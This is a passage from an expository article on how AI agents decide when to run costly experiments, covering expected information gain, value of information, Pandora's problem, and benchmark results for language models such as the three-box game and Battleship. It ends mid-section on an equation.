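# Whether AI agents spend costly experiments wisely, and how to measure it

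## What it means to spend an experiment well

An AI agent that does research is usually a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) running in a loop with tools. It can order a laboratory assay, start a training run, pay for a search or ask a person a question, then read the result and continue. Here, an experiment, or test, is any action that an agent takes to learn something and that uses money, time or computing power. Its design is everything the agent decides beforehand: what to vary, what to measure, how precisely and how many times. At each turn the agent can run another test, think further about its existing results, or commit, which means settling on an answer and accepting the consequences.

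Statisticians worked on parts of this problem long before there were AI agents. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the subject to the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century, when Ronald Fisher and his collaborators looked for field layouts that made a hypothesis test as sensitive as possible. Abraham Wald, who saw that the same ideas applied well outside farming, formally defined the efficiency of a design in 1943. They mostly took the trial as given and studied how to lay it out. Whether a trial is worth running depends on what the experimenter already believes and on what depends on the answer. The theory for that came in the 1950s and 1960s in two versions. One measures how much a test is expected to teach, and the other measures how much it is expected to improve a decision.

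### What a test teaches

Take a compound that may or may not act on a disease target. An agent has read what there is to read about it and gives it a probability of 0.3 of being active. Those odds, 0.3 for active and 0.7 for inactive, are the agent's prior: the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world before it sees a result. The agent can buy an assay that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Afterwards it should hold new probabilities, its posterior, and Bayes' rule fixes what they are:

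$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)\, p(\theta)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown state, $\xi$ is the design and $y$ is the result. The assay is positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Active compounds account for 0.24 of that 0.38, so a positive result raises the probability of activity to about 0.63. A negative result lowers it to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10.

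To put a number on how much the agent has learned, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is Shannon entropy:

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_\theta p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. At a probability of 0.3, the agent's entropy is 0.88 bits. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.)

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by how much of this uncertainty they remove, for cases where the experimenter wants knowledge of the world and has no particular decision to reach. The quantity now goes by the name of expected information gain, or EIG. It is the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy, averaged over the results that might come back:

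$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\big]$$

For the assay, a negative result leaves 0.46 bits of uncertainty and a positive one leaves 0.95. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38, these average 0.645 bits, so the EIG is 0.88 − 0.645, or about 0.24 bits. A positive result leaves the agent more uncertain than it was, because it moves the probability from 0.3 to 0.63, which is closer to 0.5. As Huan and his co-authors point out, conditioning on data reduces entropy on average, but a single result can increase it.

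The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to compute and shows a trap:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(y \mid \xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta, \xi)]\big]$$

The first term is how unsure the agent is of the result. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the truth. For the assay these are 0.96 and 0.72 bits, and the difference is again 0.24. An agent that simply chose the experiment whose result it could least predict would ignore the second term. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this mistake with a game of 20 Questions in which the player is trying to identify a famous man born in the twentieth century. (The numbers here are illustrative.) The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain by 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 of that would remain if the player knew who the man was, so the question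 is worth 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is uncertain by 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of that would remain, so the question is worth only 0.01 bits. The agent would still rank the two questions almost equally.

Lindley's measure began as a measure of knowledge, but it also has a basis in decision theory. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* notes that Lindley fitted it into a general account of experiments as decisions in 1972. José Bernardo went further in 1979, with an argument that Huan and his co-authors summarise. Suppose the agent's final act is to report a probability distribution, and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Running an experiment then improves the expected payoff by exactly the experiment's EIG. EIG is therefore the right measure of an experiment's value for an agent whose job is to hold accurate beliefs,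 but most agents have a different job.

### What a test is worth

Now give the compound some money. Developing it pays +100 if it is active and −50 if it is not. Dropping it pays 0. The value of information is how much better the agent's final decision is expected to be with the result than without it, before subtracting the price. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply the idea to language-model agents that must decide whether to question a user, credit it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work of 1961 and Ronald Howard's of 1966. Write $b$ for the agent's current beliefs, $b_y$ for its beliefs after result $y$, and $U(\theta, a)$ for the payoff of action $a$ in state $\theta$. Then

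$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a), \qquad \mathrm{VoI}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[V(b_y)\big] - V(b)$$

Without the assay, developing the compound has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so the agent should drop it, and $V(b)$ is 0. A negative result makes developing even less attractive, so the agent still drops the compound and gets 0. After a positive result, the probability of activity is 0.63 and developing has an expected payoff of about 44.7. A positive result occurs 38% of the time, so the assay is worth 0.38 × 44.7 ≈ 17. If the assay costs 5, the agent should buy it, for an expected net gain of 12. If it costs 20, the agent should drop the compound untested, because buying the assay would lose 3 on average.

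All of the 17 comes from the positive result, the one that raised the agent's entropy. That result is valuable because it changes what the agent does. With these payoffs, the agent should develop only if the probability of activity is above one third, so a test has value to the extent that it can move the agent's estimate across that threshold. The table illustrates this with the EIG and value for versions of the assay with different accuracies, along with a different kind of test.

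| Test | EIG (bits) | Value before price |
|---|---|---|
| Assay right 53% of the time | 0.002 | 0 |
| Assay right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 4 |
| Assay right 70% of the time | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| Assay right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 17 |
| Assay right 90% of the time | 0.46 | 23.5 |
| Assay right every time | 0.88 | 30 |
| Crystal form of the compound | 1.00 | 0 |

If the assay's accuracy is below about 54%, the agent would not develop even after a positive result, so the assay provides a little information but has no value. Above that, the value rises with accuracy, but not in proportion to the EIG. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy nearly doubles the EIG but adds only 6.5 to the value, so an agent that can buy just one assay should pay at most 6.5 extra for the 90% version.

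The last row is the extreme case. Suppose the compound crystallises in one of two equally likely forms, and the form doesn't affect whether the compound works or what it would earn. A test that reveals the form with certainty gives a full bit of information, more than a perfect assay does. A rational agent should still pay nothing for the test, because the result wouldn't change what the agent does.

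The bit in the last row counts only because crystal form was on the list of things to learn about. The standard repair is to compute the EIG only for the quantity that matters and treat everything else as a nuisance. The choice of quantity can change which experiment is best. Huan and his co-authors describe a problem of where to place a single sensor in a field with a drifting contaminant. The best place is near the middle if the aim is to locate the source, but markedly different if the aim is to predict the concentration at a given spot later on. The repair is only partial, though. The 53% assay concerns exactly the right quantity and is still worthless, which the EIG cannot reflect because its formula does not include payoffs.

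An experiment's worth can also be measured in different ways. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three measures. The expected monetary benefit of the information is the usual one for someone indifferent to risk. The other two, for people who do mind risk, are the rise in expected utility and the most one should be willing to pay for the information. For an agent that simply maximises average money, as in the compound example, all three are equal. When risk attitude matters they can differ, and the paper advises against the expected-utility measure.

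A larger caveat is that EIG and value of information are both computed from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose only one in ten compounds like this one is active, but the agent believes three in ten are. If it buys the assay and develops the compound whenever the result is positive, it earns on average 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = −1 before the price of the assay, instead of the 17 it expected. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the method works only as well as the model behind it matches reality, and that it can fail badly when no setting of the model fits the truth. They add that a rule of thumb can be the better choice where nobody can build an accurate model. An agent can therefore reason perfectly from a bad prior and still waste money, so anyone scoring it has to decide whether to blame the reasoning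 or the prior.

### Choosing which labels to buy

In machine learning, the case where each test reveals the label of one data point is called active learning. In *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta), the learner has a collection of points whose labels are hidden until it requests them, and it wants an accurate classifier without requesting many. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the hope that a learner that picks its own training data can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels.

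Searching for a threshold shows clearly how many tests an agent can save by choosing which ones to run. Suppose 1,024 doses of a drug are numbered from weakest to strongest, and the agent must find the lowest one that works. Every stronger dose works too, and the agent has no idea where the threshold lies. Testing upwards from the weakest dose could take 1,023 tests. If the agent tests dose 512 first, success means the threshold is at 512 or below, and failure means it is above, so 512 candidates remain either way. Halving the remaining candidates with each test finds the threshold in ten tests.

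The agent begins with 10 bits of uncertainty (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024), and each halving test removes one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. A first test on the weakest dose has an expected information gain (EIG) of only about 0.011 bits, because the agent can already be almost certain that it will fail. Ten well-placed tests can therefore remove as much uncertainty as a thousand badly placed ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the general count as $\log_2(m) + 1$ label requests, where a learner that takes labels as they come would use $m$. For 1,024 points that makes 11, because an extra label is needed to cover the possibility that no point lies above the threshold.

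A passive learner, which gets labels for points drawn at random, does not have to label every point if it can tolerate some error. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of labels that grows like $1/\varepsilon$, against $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for binary search. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives both figures but adds that exponential savings typically appear only for relatively simple families of classifier and under favourable noise. If a label can be wrong, one bad answer early on sends the binary search into the wrong half for good, so the agent has to repeat tests. And if exactly one of the 1,024 doses worked, with no order to the rest, each failed test would rule out only one candidate, and choosing cleverly would save nothing. So a small advantage over random testing does not by itself show that an agent chose badly, because the problem may have had no structure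 to exploit.

Rainforth and his co-authors treat Bayesian active learning as a special case of adaptive experimental design in which the designs are the data points to label. The usual score for a candidate label is its EIG about the model's parameters. They mention a recent criticism that people who train a classifier want good predictions, and that information about the parameters can be irrelevant to any prediction the classifier will be used to make. This is the same problem as in the crystal-form example.

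### When to stop, and how far ahead to look

In the dose example the agent stops when nothing is left to learn. Once tests have prices it should usually stop sooner. Subtract the price $c$ from the value of each available test:

$$\mathrm{NetVoI}(\xi) = \mathrm{VoI}(\xi) - c(\xi)$$

Dong and colleagues have their agents run the test with the highest net value, provided that value is positive, then update their beliefs and look again. When no test has a positive net value, the agent commits to an answer. They contrast this rule with the common practice of asking questions until confidence passes a fixed level, however serious a mistake would be. In their experiments, the reward is 1 for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. A question that raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points is therefore worth 0.05 in the animal game and 0.5 in the diagnosis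 task. If asking deducts 0.1 from the reward, the agent should ask in the diagnosis task but commit to a guess in the animal game, even if its confidence is the same in both.

EIG does not determine when an agent should stop experimenting. Because EIG is never negative, an agent that maximises it has no reason to decline another test until someone sets how much money a bit of information is worth. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* that designing informative experiments and recognising when one knows enough are distinct skills, and they train their model with a separate reward for each.

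The rule above is flawed because it values each test as if it were the last. Statisticians call such a choice myopic, or greedy. Suppose the assay costs 2, the agent can repeat it as often as it likes, and errors are independent from one run to the next. The first assay comes back negative, which lowers the probability that the compound is active to about 0.10. A second negative wouldn't change the agent's decision to drop the compound. Neither would a positive, because it would only cancel the first result and bring the probability back to 0.3, where the agent still drops the compound. The second assay therefore has a value of 0 and a net value of −2, so the myopic agent stops testing and drops the compound.

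An agent that looks two steps ahead, however, should buy the second assay. There is a 26% chance that the result is positive, which would put the agent back at 0.3, where it started, with the option to buy an assay worth 17 for a price of 2. The chance of reaching that position is worth 0.26 × 15, or about 3.9. Subtracting the second assay's price of 2 leaves an expected gain of nearly 1.9. The second assay is worth buying only because it may lead to that later purchase.

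A rule that says what to do next, given everything seen so far, is a policy. What the agent really wants is the best policy over the whole sequence, and one can write down what that is. Let $s$ be the agent's situation before experiment $k$, meaning its current beliefs plus any physical facts that matter, such as where a movable sensor stands. Let $r$ be the immediate reward net of the price, and $s'$ the situation after the result. Then the value of being in $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation of dynamic programming:

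$$V_k(s) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, r_k(s, \xi, y) + V_{k+1}(s') \,\big]$$

Planning starts from the last experiment, where there are no later experiments to consider, and works backwards. The available actions can include committing early.

Huan and his colleagues compared three ways of positioning a mobile sensor that takes four measurements of a contaminant plume as the wind carries it across a field. The score is the information gained about the source minus a penalty for moving the sensor. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a batch design, which fixes all four positions in advance, averaged 2.856, a greedy policy averaged 3.057, and a policy trained to look ahead averaged 3.435. The greedy sensor tends to chase the latest estimate of where the source is. The batch design can account for where the plume will drift but cannot respond to what it finds on the way, and the look-ahead policy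 does both. Looking ahead improved on the greedy score by more than the greedy policy improved on the batch design, but this is one problem with one penalty, and the gap will differ elsewhere. In a linear problem with Gaussian noise, how much the agent will learn does not depend on the results, so under the usual information criteria the batch plan is already as good as any.

The equation for the best policy is short but hard to solve. One reason is the number of possible paths. An agent with ten possible tests, each with two possible results, faces 20 branches at every step, which makes 3.2 million paths over five steps and about ten trillion over ten. Another is that the situation $s$ is a probability distribution. When results or designs vary continuously, the agent could arrive at uncountably many distributions, and each step along each path needs its own Bayesian update. Exact solutions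 exist for special cases, including some where each option has its own reservation price and the agent need only compare those prices, but in general there is no closed-form solution. Huan and his co-authors give running times for one approximate dynamic-programming method on a test problem with a single unknown number and only two experiments. On a laptop, the method took 837 seconds to train and 24,396 seconds, close to seven hours, to test. It reached 0.775, compared with an exact optimum of 0.783, which can be worked out on paper for this problem.

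Even the myopic choice can take a lot of computation. To estimate the EIG of one design by simulation, the agent averages over imagined results, and for each result it averages again over possible states of the world. With a thousand of each, a single candidate design requires a million evaluations. Half a century ago, this made Lindley's criterion mostly impractical. Rainforth et al. credit much of the recent change to methods that learn an approximation of the inner average once and reuse it, so the agent no longer has to repeat the inner simulation for every imagined result.

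The other change is to train the policy in advance. In deep adaptive design, which the same review describes, a neural network is trained on simulated experiments to map the history of designs and results directly to the next design. The heavy computation happens before the first real test, and each decision afterwards takes almost no time. *Step-DAD* (2025) notes that the traditional loop has to update the model and search for the next design at every step, which often makes it impractical in real time, and that it is also myopic. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) instead trains a policy to maximise the information gained over the whole sequence. Greedy choice is still used because it is simple, works when the number of experiments is unknown, and in some settings is guaranteed to come close to the optimum.

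### Regret, and three ways to go wrong

Scoring an agent's choices requires a reference policy, which is an ideal or competent strategy to compare them with. Regret is the expected payoff of the best choice minus that of the agent's choice. In the earlier example of a single assay priced at 5, buying the assay is worth 12, dropping the compound untested is worth 0, and developing it untested is worth −5. The regrets are therefore 0, 12 and 17.

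Regret leaves out luck. An agent that buys the assay, gets a false positive and loses 50 on development has zero regret because it did nothing wrong. An agent that develops the compound blind and earns 100 by luck still has a regret of 17. But to calculate regret, the scorer must know the probabilities and the payoffs. These are given in a toy problem, but nobody has them in a working laboratory, so the scorer has to compare the agent with some competent strategy or judge it by results.

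Over-acting is paying for tests or other actions whose expected benefit is below their price. Buying the 80% assay for 20 is a mild case, with a regret of 3. Paying anything to learn the crystal form is a clearer case because the result has no expected benefit, yet an agent that ranks tests by raw information gain would make this mistake.

Over-deliberating is continuing to reason when a cheap test would settle the matter sooner. The theory of experimental design overlooks this problem. Huan et al. acknowledge that their field presumes many calculations are worthwhile when planning an experiment, because calculations may be far cheaper than the experiments they improve. That presumption can be false for an agent that pays for every word of its reasoning. Suppose an assay costs 2, and the agent first spends 10 on computing to reason from the compound's structure. It ends with the same probability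 it started with, 0.3, and orders the assay anyway. It has chosen the right test, but the 10 it spent on reasoning could have bought five more assays. In principle, a step of thinking has a value and a cost, as a test does, so the agent can apply the same rule to both.

Premature commitment is settling on an answer when a further test would have been worth its price. The agent that drops the compound untested when the assay costs 5 commits too early, and so does the myopic agent that gives up after one negative result when the assay costs 2. An agent can also over-act and commit too early on the same compound, by paying for the crystal form and then deciding without the assay, so neither fault can be detected by counting tests. Counting right answers doesn't work either, because the compound is inactive seven times in ten, and in those cases the agent that dropped it untested is correct.

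## Checking or committing: agents against an exactly known best policy

A few search problems are simple enough for a scorer to work out the best policy exactly. The best known is Pandora's problem, which Weitzman (1979) solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* with a rule short enough to apply by hand.

### Pandora's boxes

Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. She knows the fee for opening each box and the probability of each prize it might hold. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops when she likes. She then keeps the best prize she has found and pays the fee for each box she opened.

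In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop either or both of two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Omega costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. (Weitzman also included interest and delays, which the figures here leave out, as does *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023).) The department should develop omega first, for an expected payoff of 78, against 75 if it starts with alpha. This is true even though alpha is cheaper, less risky and worth more on its own (62.5 after its fee, against 28 for omega). If omega succeeds, the department can skip alpha and save the fee. If it starts with alpha, omega is still worth trying whatever alpha saves, so the department always pays both fees.

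The rule that gives this answer assigns each box a reservation price $z_i$, which solves

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)\big]$$

where $c_i$ is the fee and $x_i$ the unknown prize. If Pandora already held a prize of exactly $z_i$, she would be indifferent between opening box $i$ and stopping. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so the price is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so it is 140. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best prize exceeds the price of every box still closed. A box's price depends on nothing outside that box, so a hundred boxes need a hundred small calculations and no search through possible orders. Alpha's lower outcome doesn't enter its price at all. It could be 0 instead of 55 and the price would still be 70, because the reason to open a box early is the chance that it ends the search. If every box holds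 either nothing or the same prize, the rule reduces to trying first whatever offers the highest probability of success per dollar.

The rule applies only if the boxes are independent and Pandora must open a box before she can take it. Weitzman warned that it does not readily generalise. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if she may take a box unopened, finding the best policy becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. An agent doing research usually violates both conditions, because one result bears on several hypotheses and the agent can act on a hypothesis it never tested.

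### One prize, three boxes

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) built a game that has both of these complications but is small enough to solve exactly. One box holds a prize worth 1 and the others are empty. The agent can check a box to learn whether the prize is there, or commit to a box and end the game. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a lower $\gamma$ means each check reduces the reward more. The software equivalent is choosing between writing a test for a suspected bug and going straight to the fix.

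If the agent checks at all, it should check the likeliest box. Let $q$ be that box's probability and $V'$ the value of the game that remains if the box is empty. Then

$$V = \max\big\{\, q,\ \gamma\,[\,q + (1-q)\,V'\,] \,\big\}$$

A prize is in one of three boxes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the discount is 0.8. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Guessing is then worth 0.6, but one more check will locate the prize for certain and is worth 0.8. The first check is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72, against 0.5 for guessing at the outset. At a discount of 0.4, guessing is better after an empty first box, so the first check is worth only 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.32 and the agent should guess immediately.

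| Discount | Guess now | Check once, then commit | Check up to twice, then commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Ding and his co-authors summarise the best policy as committing once the top probability exceeds the discount $\gamma$. Committing is right in that case, because no plan that starts with a check can earn more than $\gamma$. With three boxes, it can also be right when the top probability is lower. In the middle row, the top probability of 0.5 is below the discount of 0.6, and committing is still better. For these odds, checking becomes better only when the discount exceeds about 0.618. This error doesn't affect their results, because they score agents against the full recursion.

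The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters. It played 100 games with three boxes, with and without being told the probabilities, and with its thinking mode (in which it writes out its reasoning before acting) on or off.

| Condition | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given, thinking on | 94% | 0.625 |
| Probabilities given, thinking off | 20% | 0.436 |
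| Probabilities withheld, thinking on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities withheld, thinking off | 11% | 0.441 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The two low figures in the middle of the table have different causes. In one game, the probabilities for the three boxes were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28 and the discount was 0.2, so the agent should have guessed the second box at once. With thinking on but no probabilities given, the model assumed that each box had a one-third chance, calculated that guessing beat checking, and concluded that it didn't matter which box it guessed. This reasoning was sound, since the model had no other odds to use. With the probabilities given but thinking off, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third. That plan had an expected value of about 0.05, compared with 0.68 for guessing the second box immediately. The prize happened to be in the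 third box, so the model earned 0.04, although guessing the second box would have earned nothing.

### When the agent has to supply the odds

In practice, agents aren't given the probabilities they need. Ding and colleagues' second task asks 1,000 factual questions about obscure subjects. The agent can answer from memory or retrieve a document first, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Always answering from memory gets 22.6% right and always retrieving gets 57.8% right, but after the discount, retrieving scores slightly lower on average (0.213 against 0.226). The agent should retrieve only when its chance of being right afterwards, times the discount, is at least its chance of being right now. The prompt gives the discount and the chance after retrieval, but the agent has to judge how likely its memory is to be right.

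Qwen3-8B is very bad at judging whether its answers from memory are correct. Its calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, was 0.618 on these questions. Fewer than a quarter of its answers from memory were correct, so a gap that large must be mostly overconfidence. Ding et al. then used separate questions to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into the actual success rate at that confidence. This rescaling cut the error to 0.029, so the model's stated confidence did carry some information about what it knew, but on the wrong scale.

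Calibrate-Then-Act gives the agent such corrected estimates before it chooses. This helped only a little on the questions. With thinking off and no estimate, the model retrieved 97.7% of the time, regardless of the penalty for retrieving, and earned a reward of 0.244. Thinking lowered the retrieval rate to 61.4% and raised the reward to 0.283. Adding the corrected estimate raised the reward to 0.293. The overall retrieval rate rose only slightly, to 65.3%, but the model retrieved more often when the penalty was low and less often when it was high.

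Overconfidence alone cannot explain the uncorrected behaviour. Retrieval in this task is worth at most about 0.65 × 0.58, or 0.38, so an agent that believed its own inflated confidence and applied the right rule would hardly ever retrieve, but the thinking model retrieved on most questions. Its choices were only loosely connected to its confidence. Ding and colleagues found that it rarely expressed its sense of what it knew as a number. It tended to answer if it came up with a plausible answer and retrieve if it didn't.

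In the third task the agent must read a data file whose format it doesn't know: which character separates the columns, which one marks quotations, and whether to skip the first row. It can pay for a test that reveals one of these three features, or pay to run its code on a guess. File names offer hints, and the relative prices of tests and runs vary. At one extreme, testing all three features costs as much as six runs, so the agent should usually try its best guess. At the other, one run costs as much as four tests, so a failed guess costs more than testing everything.

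Here the researchers also used reinforcement learning, which runs the model on many practice tasks and adjusts it towards behaviour that earned more reward. The reward was the discounted payoff alone, whereas Hartmann and colleagues add a separate reward for information gained.

| Agent | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no format estimates | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with estimates | 94.5% | 0.240 |
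| Trained, no estimates | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with estimates | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The agent trained without estimates always tested before its first run of the code, whatever the price. It got nearly everything right but spent more on testing than it needed to. The file names in its training data contained the same hints that the researchers used to build the estimates, but it did not learn to use them. The agent trained with estimates varied its approach with the price. Its advantage over the other trained agent was statistically clear only when running code cost no more than testing. When running code cost more, always testing first was already close to the best policy.

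A simple fixed strategy takes the most likely format from the estimates and runs the code first. The trained agent did significantly better than this strategy only when the penalty for running code was highest. At the other three penalty levels, the fixed strategy did about as well without any deliberation. The quality of the estimates mattered more than deliberation. When Ding and colleagues replaced the estimates with uniform odds, the average reward fell to 0.251, below that of the agent trained with no estimates. Confidently wrong odds lowered it to 0.203.

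### Right beliefs, wrong purchase

In the box game, a small model chose almost perfectly once it had the odds, which suggests that poor choices come from wrong beliefs. But the choice was easy, with only three boxes and one kind of check. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven newer models on 324 harder scenarios, each with three successive decisions about whether to rely on a fallible partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompt states the costs and how the partner behaves, so the best policy can again be computed exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in between 56.5% and 81.5%.

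In 32 of the scenarios, no opening test was worth its fee. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. All the models together made 108 such purchases, and 61 of those tests would have had no value even if free, because no result could have changed a later decision. This is the crystal-form mistake from the drug example, and current models made it even though they could see the prices. In another scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later expected losses by 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, so a general tendency to check doesn't explain all the errors.

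Chu and Huang could partly separate belief from choice by showing a model two versions of a partner's history and comparing its decisions. Sonnet 5 changed or kept its decision as it should have in all 36 pairs, but both decisions were the best available in only 86.1% of them. For instance, it was right to buy a stricter contract after a partner's failure than after a success, but the one it bought after a success was already stricter than it needed. Giving the models the exact probabilities had worked well in the box game, but in the 24 scenarios where the researchers tried it here, it corrected some errors and introduced new ones. Poor beliefs are enough to explain the errors in the box game, but most of these models also have trouble working out what a belief is worth in money.

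The scenarios also show why matching the best policy is a crude score. Gemini 3.8 Flash got all three decisions right more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.5% vs. 77.8% of the time), but Gemini's average regret, scaled to what was at stake in each decision, was three times as high because its mistakes were more serious.

### People buy the wrong amount too

Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, ran a comparable experiment with 3,200 people recruited online. Each evaluator judged whether job candidates had scored in the top half on a test, knowing whether 40% or 60% of each candidate's group had done so. Half the evaluators could buy up to five signals about each candidate for 5 cents apiece, and each signal was right 75% of the time. A correct judgement paid a bonus of $7 and a wrong one paid 50 cents.

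The first signal raises the chance of a correct judgement from 60% to 75%, which is worth about 98 cents. An ideal Bayesian buyer would always take at least three signals. The evaluators took 2.3 on average, with fewer than three in 54% of cases and none in 25%. In about half of cases, they stopped when, by their own stated belief, another signal was worth more than 50 cents. They misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for evaluators who had to look at all five signals.

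Short-sightedness may explain some of this. After one signal that agrees with the group's record, a second signal cannot change the judgement by itself, so a buyer who looks only one step ahead stops there, just as the myopic agent gave up after one negative assay. Short-sightedness doesn't explain buying nothing, but mental effort might. Only one evaluator in ten received a bonus, for one of five candidates, so that 98-cent signal was worth about 2 cents on average, and Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the mental effort of using it.

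People also sometimes buy too much information. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), 81% of subjects bought fewer than the optimal three signals when each was right 73% of the time, but most also bought at least one signal when it was right only 55% of the time and not worth its price. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) found that people bought too little on average, but describes the wider experimental evidence as mixed. A tendency to buy a moderate amount whatever the signal is worth would fit these results better than a general reluctance to pay. The file-reading agent showed a similar pattern when it tested first at every price.

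### What the games make easy

The result with a small model was a poor guide to larger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol handled much harder decisions about as well as Qwen3-8B handled the boxes, but several other newer models did not. The other simplifications are harder to assess. In the box game, the agent has only two kinds of action, and checks are never wrong. The prompt also solves much of the problem for the agent by stating the discount and telling it to balance gathering information against acting in time. Benchmarks with priced tools, such as EcoAgent-Bench, offer more actions, but they also state the prices.

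When agents have more tests to choose from, they must also decide which one to run, which is hardly an issue when the best choice is always to check the most likely box. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to discover hidden rules by choosing their own probes, and giving them extra evidence raised their scores by 9.4 points on average. Probes carried no penalty, so the benchmark cannot show whether the agents stopped at the right time.

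None of these games penalizes thinking, either. Qwen3-8B needed its thinking mode to play the boxes game well, and it wrote hundreds of words to decide on a single guess, but the discount depended only on the number of checks.

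## Asking or shooting: language models play Battleship

Unlike the agents in the box game, Battleship players have to make up their own tests in plain English, and most possible questions are poor. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) makes the board game cooperative, with two players. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, are hidden on an 8×8 board. The Captain sees only the tiles uncovered so far and on each turn either fires at a tile or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no, which rules out questions like "Where are all the ships?" The Captain gets up to 15 questions and 40 shots.

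The researchers recruited 42 people online, in pairs, and recorded 126 games on 18 boards. Each hit added 20 cents to a player's bonus and each miss took off 10 cents, but questions cost nothing. The models' scores also depend only on their shots. The number of questions is limited, but asking them carries no penalty, so a Captain has no reason to leave useful ones unasked. The game is a good test of whether an agent can get and use information, but a weaker test of whether it can judge when information isn't worth getting.

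*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, looked at single questions about half-finished 6×6 boards. The answers could tell the asker something new for 97% of people's questions, compared with 59% of GPT-4's, even after GPT-4 had seen examples of human questions. Nobody continued the games after the question, so the study couldn't show whether a better question led to a better shot.

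### From a question to a number of bits

There are about a billion legal boards, too many to run every possible question against all of them. Grand and colleagues wrote a program, called the calculator here, that works with a sample:

1. The calculator draws random boards that fit the tiles uncovered so far and gives them equal weights.
2. A language model translates the question into a short Python program that takes a board and returns yes or no. For "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" the program looks up one cell.
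3. The calculator runs that program on every sampled board. The combined weight of the boards that return "yes" is $p$, the probability that the true answer is yes.
4. After the Spotter replies, the calculator multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with the reply by 0.9 and of each board that disagrees by 0.1. It then rescales the weights and redraws the sample to favour the likelier boards.

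The 0.1 is $\varepsilon$, the assumed rate of wrong answers. Human Spotters answered 92.5% of questions correctly. Some questions were vague. When one player asked whether the red ship was close to the green one, the human Spotter said no, but the researchers all thought the answer was yes. In the experiments with model Captains, the Spotter was always GPT-5, which wrote a program to work out each answer and correctly answered 94% of the questions people had asked.

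With noisy answers, the expected information gain (EIG) of a question is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

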